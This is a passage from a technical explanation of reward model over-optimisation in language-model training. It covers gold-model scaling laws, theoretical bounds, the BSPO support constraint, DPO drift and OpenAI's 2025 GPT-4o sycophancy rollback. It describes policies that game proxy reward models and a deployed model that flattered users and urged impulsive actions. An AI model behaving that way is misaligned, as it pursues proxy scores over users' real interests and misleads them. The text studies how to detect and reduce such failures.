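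Language models differ from robot control in ways that affect how the earlier results carry over. The transitions are known, so only the reward is uncertain. Training also starts from a model that already writes fluently, so its first replies are close to ones the reward model can score reliably, whereas many of the unrestricted robot runs never got far beyond flailing. Failed searches should therefore be rarer, which makes reward hacking easier to see.

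The third difference is the action space. A torque of 0.51 is close to a torque of 0.50, so PRC can limit actions to a box around the clone's output. Tokens have no such neighbours, so a restriction has to use their probabilities instead. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{450}$ possible replies of 100 tokens, and any set of comparisons covers almost none of them.

### A gold model in place of the true reward

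Measuring how true reward changes with optimisation takes far more human judgments than most researchers can afford. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. Gao and colleagues trained smaller *proxy* reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels, then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

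They optimised in two ways. One was PPO, with no KL penalty in most runs. The other was *best-of-n* sampling, which draws $n$ replies from the initial policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL divergence from the initial policy has a simple formula, $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, and with gold scores shifted so that the initial policy averages zero, these curves fit the results:

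$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. In both formulas, $\alpha$ sets the initial rise in gold score and $\beta$ sets the later decline. Gao and colleagues show the fitted values only in charts, so the table uses invented values for best-of-n, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.3$.

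| Replies sampled, $n$ | KL divergence | $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 43 | 2.8 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

With these coefficients, the gold score peaks at about 43 samples and has lost most of its gain by 60,000, although the proxy score keeps rising. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it still predicted the gold scores well when they then ran the experiment up to 60,000. This successful prediction is stronger evidence for the formula than a curve fitted after all the data were in.

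Best-of-n also shows that a modest KL divergence guarantees little about the proxy's error. At $n = 1{,}000$, the KL divergence is only 5.9, but the chi-squared divergence is about 499. The inequality behind the chi-squared penalty therefore allows the proxy's average error on the chosen replies to be up to 22 times its typical error on the initial policy's replies.

Ordinary noise can't explain why the gold score falls instead of levelling off. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with mean zero and equal variance, a reply with a proxy score of 2 has an expected gold score of 1, and one with a proxy score of 4 has an expected gold score of 2. Selecting replies with higher proxy scores would therefore still raise the expected gold score, though only by half as much. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to replies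 outside the proxy's training distribution, where a pattern such as "longer is better" no longer holds. This is a plausible reading of the curves, but they did not measure how unfamiliar the replies were.

For the paper's riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 samples was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 defined a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The gold model also scores riddle answers imperfectly, so a higher gold score does not necessarily mean a better answer by human standards.

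### What the KL penalty changed

Gao and colleagues also trained policies with KL penalties of different weights. At a given KL divergence, a penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably change the gold score. The penalty only made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would.

The theory of the KL penalty makes this result less surprising. The policy that maximises the penalised objective has the highest learned reward of any policy at the same KL distance from the clone. Training that gets closer to this optimum raises the learned reward, but the objective does not favour replies on which the reward model is accurate. The penalty can still prevent a collapse if its weight is set so that training stops near the peak gold score, but finding that weight requires measuring the gold score. Gao and colleagues caution that the result may be sensitive to training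 settings.

The KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing how much different methods optimise. PPO needed a far larger divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, partly because a policy can change in ways that affect neither the proxy nor the gold score. The methods' curves looked more alike when compared by proxy score, and PPO reached a higher peak. The gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, though the larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started out better.

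### How far more comparisons help

In the 2022 experiments, proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. More data helped beyond that point, but Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They prove a limit on the gain in true reward:

$$\Delta \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

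Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true reward across replies, $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all replies that suit a given prompt. The second part of the limit comes from counting the replies that suit the prompt. The $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ replies, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt, and the best of $m$ draws from a normal distribution is at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln m}$ above average. With 300,000 comparisons and $p = 0.001$, $\ln(2pM)$ is about 6.4, so increasing $K$ beyond 6.4 can't raise the limit. Raising this logarithm by one takes about 2.7 times as many comparisons.

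The proof assumes that each reply's reward is independent of every other's. Under this assumption, a reply that nobody compared has an average expected reward, and a policy loses nothing by avoiding it. Real reward models learn patterns that extend to new replies, so a policy that avoids all unfamiliar text may lose reward in a way the proof doesn't account for.

Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 replies each. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, a curve in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 99.0% for a curve in $\ln M$ and only 57% for one in $M$. These results clearly show diminishing returns, but the two logarithmic curves fit too similarly to tell which formula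 is right for this proxy. For the two larger proxies, statistical tests favoured $\sqrt{\ln M}$.

These tests selected or reweighted replies that the reference model had already written, without training a policy. They show that the problem persists with much newer and larger models, but a policy trained with PPO can produce text that the reference model would not write in 8,192 attempts.

Another option is to collect comparisons in several rounds and retrain the reward model each time. If each of $k$ rounds covers an equal share of the distance $d$ and the coefficients stay the same, Gao and colleagues calculate that retraining adds $\beta d \ln k$ to the final gold score. Going from two rounds to four would then add only as much as going from one to two. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes experiments by Wolf and colleagues that fit this pattern. Retraining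 on updated feedback slowed over-optimisation, but each round helped less than the one before.

### Lowering the value of unsupported tokens

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents the closest counterpart to restricting a robot's actions, a method called behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO). BSPO measures familiarity by the text in the reward model's training data instead of by distance from the initial policy.

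The reward model keeps the language model's original output layer, so it has two outputs, a score for the reply and a probability $\beta(a|s)$ for each possible next token. Training combines the usual preference loss with a lightly weighted loss for predicting the next token of the recorded replies. The second output in effect imitates whoever wrote those replies, and adding it hardly affected the accuracy of the scores.

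A token counts as *unsupported* if its predicted probability is no more than $\epsilon = 0.0001$. BSPO then changes how training calculates the value of a token:

$$Q_\beta(s,a) = \begin{cases} r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\big[Q_\beta(s',a')\big] & \text{if } \beta(a|s) > \epsilon, \\ Q_{\min} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose ordinary replies to a prompt score 3, but an odd token leads to a reply that the reward model scores 8. Plain PPO makes that token more likely. BSPO assigns the token a value of −15, lower than any score the reward model gives, so training makes it less likely however high the reply would have scored. To implement this, Dai and colleagues train PPO's value network to predict −15 for text that ends in an unsupported token.

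PRC makes forbidden actions impossible, whereas a BSPO policy can still write an unsupported token and has to learn not to. In theory, the two kinds of rule have the same result. Dai and colleagues prove that, with exact values and an unrestricted choice of policy, BSPO training converges to the best policy that uses only supported tokens. Once the policy stops using unsupported tokens, the values of supported ones are the same as in ordinary training. A KL penalty, by contrast, applies to any change in probability, including a shift towards a better reply that is already familiar.

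### Does support predict accuracy?

Liu and colleagues point out that a reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons matters less than its reliability on the replies that optimisation leads the policy to write. Dai and colleagues measured this reliability on replies that a policy wrote during three PPO runs. They paired each reply with the initial model's reply to the same prompt and checked whether the proxy and gold models scored the same one higher.

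| PPO run | Accuracy, replies with only supported tokens | Accuracy, replies with an unsupported token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.9% | 58.1% |
| 2 | 71.6% | 62.3% |
| 3 | 74.8% | 59.0% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the proxy's advantage over chance is more than a third smaller on replies with even one unsupported token. Such replies also became more common as training went on.

Length may account for part of the difference. The replies from plain PPO grew almost to the maximum length, and a reply of 500 tokens has ten times as many chances to include a rare token as a reply of 50. Replies from late in training have also been selected more heavily for high proxy scores, which favours overestimates even on familiar text. Comparing replies of equal length from the same stage of training would separate these effects.

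### BSPO's results

The main experiments used a gold model with 8 billion parameters, proxies with 0.8, 1.1 and 2.7 billion parameters, and 30,000 relabelled comparisons. Each policy started from Alpaca-7B, an instruction-following model. With all three proxies, BSPO's gold score rose throughout training and ended highest. Most of the alternatives peaked and then declined. These included plain PPO, PPO with a KL penalty, and two methods that combined four reward models, either by taking the lowest score or by penalising disagreement. The combined models could still all overrate the same unfamiliar replies.

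Dai and colleagues also tried several KL weights. With the KL penalty alone, the gold score began to fall at KL divergences where BSPO's was still rising. In the 2022 experiments, the gold score depended only on the KL divergence, but those runs differed only in the strength of the KL penalty. BSPO's result suggests that the gold score also depends on the direction in which a policy moves, not just how far it moves.

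Another test used GPT-4o instead of the gold model as the judge and trained the reward model on the original preference labels. The table shows each policy's win rate against the initial model.

| Method | After 79 training steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Lowest of several reward models | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

The learned reward rose for all three methods, so plain PPO's decline is consistent with reward hacking, though a four-point change could be partly noise. BSPO's lead is harder to explain as noise. The test did not include a comparison with a KL penalty, which most developers would want.

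The threshold did not need precise tuning. Values from 0.0001 down to 0.000001 worked about equally well, while 0.001 and 0.0000001 slowed improvement. Adding errors to 15% of the labels lowered every method's gold score, but BSPO still scored highest.

Support constraints still have weaknesses. The rule checks one token at a time, so it can allow a reply that as a whole is very unlike the data. The probabilities it uses also come from a trained network, which a policy could exploit as Tien and colleagues' robot exploited a learned penalty. Dai and colleagues report that BSPO's replies contained few unsupported tokens, but they counted them with the same network that the policy trained against. The gold scores and GPT-4o's judgments are better evidence because they do not depend on that network.

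The method also needs a reward model that is accurate on familiar text. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned during its own training to score apologies highly. Apologies consist of common words, so a token rule would probably allow them. The paper proposes updating the reward model during the policy's training, using the policy's internal activations, which differed clearly between over-optimised and normal replies. Dai and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add that a prompt unlike any in the comparisons may have no supported reply to fall back on.

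### Does dropping the reward model help?

Direct preference methods such as DPO have no separate reward model to exploit, but they still over-optimise. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, and varied how far each policy could move from its starting point. They then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

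As the KL divergence grew, win rates rose and then fell, and the formula Gao and colleagues proposed for reinforcement learning fitted the curve well. Policies with the weakest KL constraint performed best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model deteriorated soonest, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO. For DPO and SLiC, a policy's accuracy at ranking the preference pairs was almost unrelated to its win rate, so the decline was hard to detect from the training data alone.

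A three-reply example shows how this can happen without a reward model. Suppose one annotator prefers reply A to reply B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has compared reply C. The starting model gives A and B equal probability. DPO's loss depends only on how the ratio of A's probability to B's has changed, and with one preference each way it is lowest when the ratio stays at 1. A policy that gives A and B 50% each therefore has the same loss as one that gives them 1% each and C 98%, even though the comparisons give no reason to choose C.

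In the two-step pipeline, C's probability would depend on the score the reward model extrapolates for it. DPO extrapolates inside the policy, where a developer can't inspect the extrapolation separately. Rafailov and colleagues confirmed the effect in a small tree of possible sequences, where policies trained on a single comparison moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data. χPO, the DPO variant from Huang and colleagues, adds a penalty that addresses this kind of drift.

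Dai and colleagues prefer to call DPO's problem overfitting, since DPO doesn't use a reward model to score new replies. In their comparison, DPO won 62% of the time against plain PPO, which optimised a reward model without a KL penalty, but only 26% against BSPO, which optimised one within familiar text. Developers normally use PPO with a KL penalty, so the first result doesn't show that DPO beats PPO in normal use.

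### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and soon withdrew the update because it flattered users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April, changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

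OpenAI trains its chat models by reinforcement learning on a weighted mix of reward signals. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery, and that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable replies. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

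OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the sycophantic update. Scores on standard test sets looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead based on the user results. The user trial relied partly on the same kind of approval used in training, so it was poorly suited to revealing a flaw in that approval.

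The case shows that optimising preference signals can make a widely used product worse while the developer's measurements look favourable. It is weaker evidence about out-of-distribution actions. OpenAI published no reward curves, and several things changed at once, so outsiders can't confirm that a learned reward rose as true quality fell.

An outside observer also couldn't distinguish between two explanations for the flattery. In the first, the rated replies contained only mild praise, which users liked, and the reward signal extrapolated that preference to extreme flattery that hardly anyone had rated. Keeping the model close to the rated replies would then have helped. In the second, users had already given a thumbs-up to plenty of strong flattery. The reward signal would have predicted the ratings correctly, but the ratings would have been a poor measure of what was good for users, and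 a model kept close to the rated replies could have flattered them just as much.

OpenAI's remarks about short-term feedback and the approval in the user trial fit the second explanation better, but they don't rule out the first. Experiments with a gold model can't distinguish the two either, because in those experiments the labeller's judgment is correct by definition. Gao and colleagues say the main thing their set-up leaves out is the gap between labels and what people actually want. OpenAI could investigate by checking how many of the replies in the ratings it used were as flattering as the April model's, and how users had rated them.
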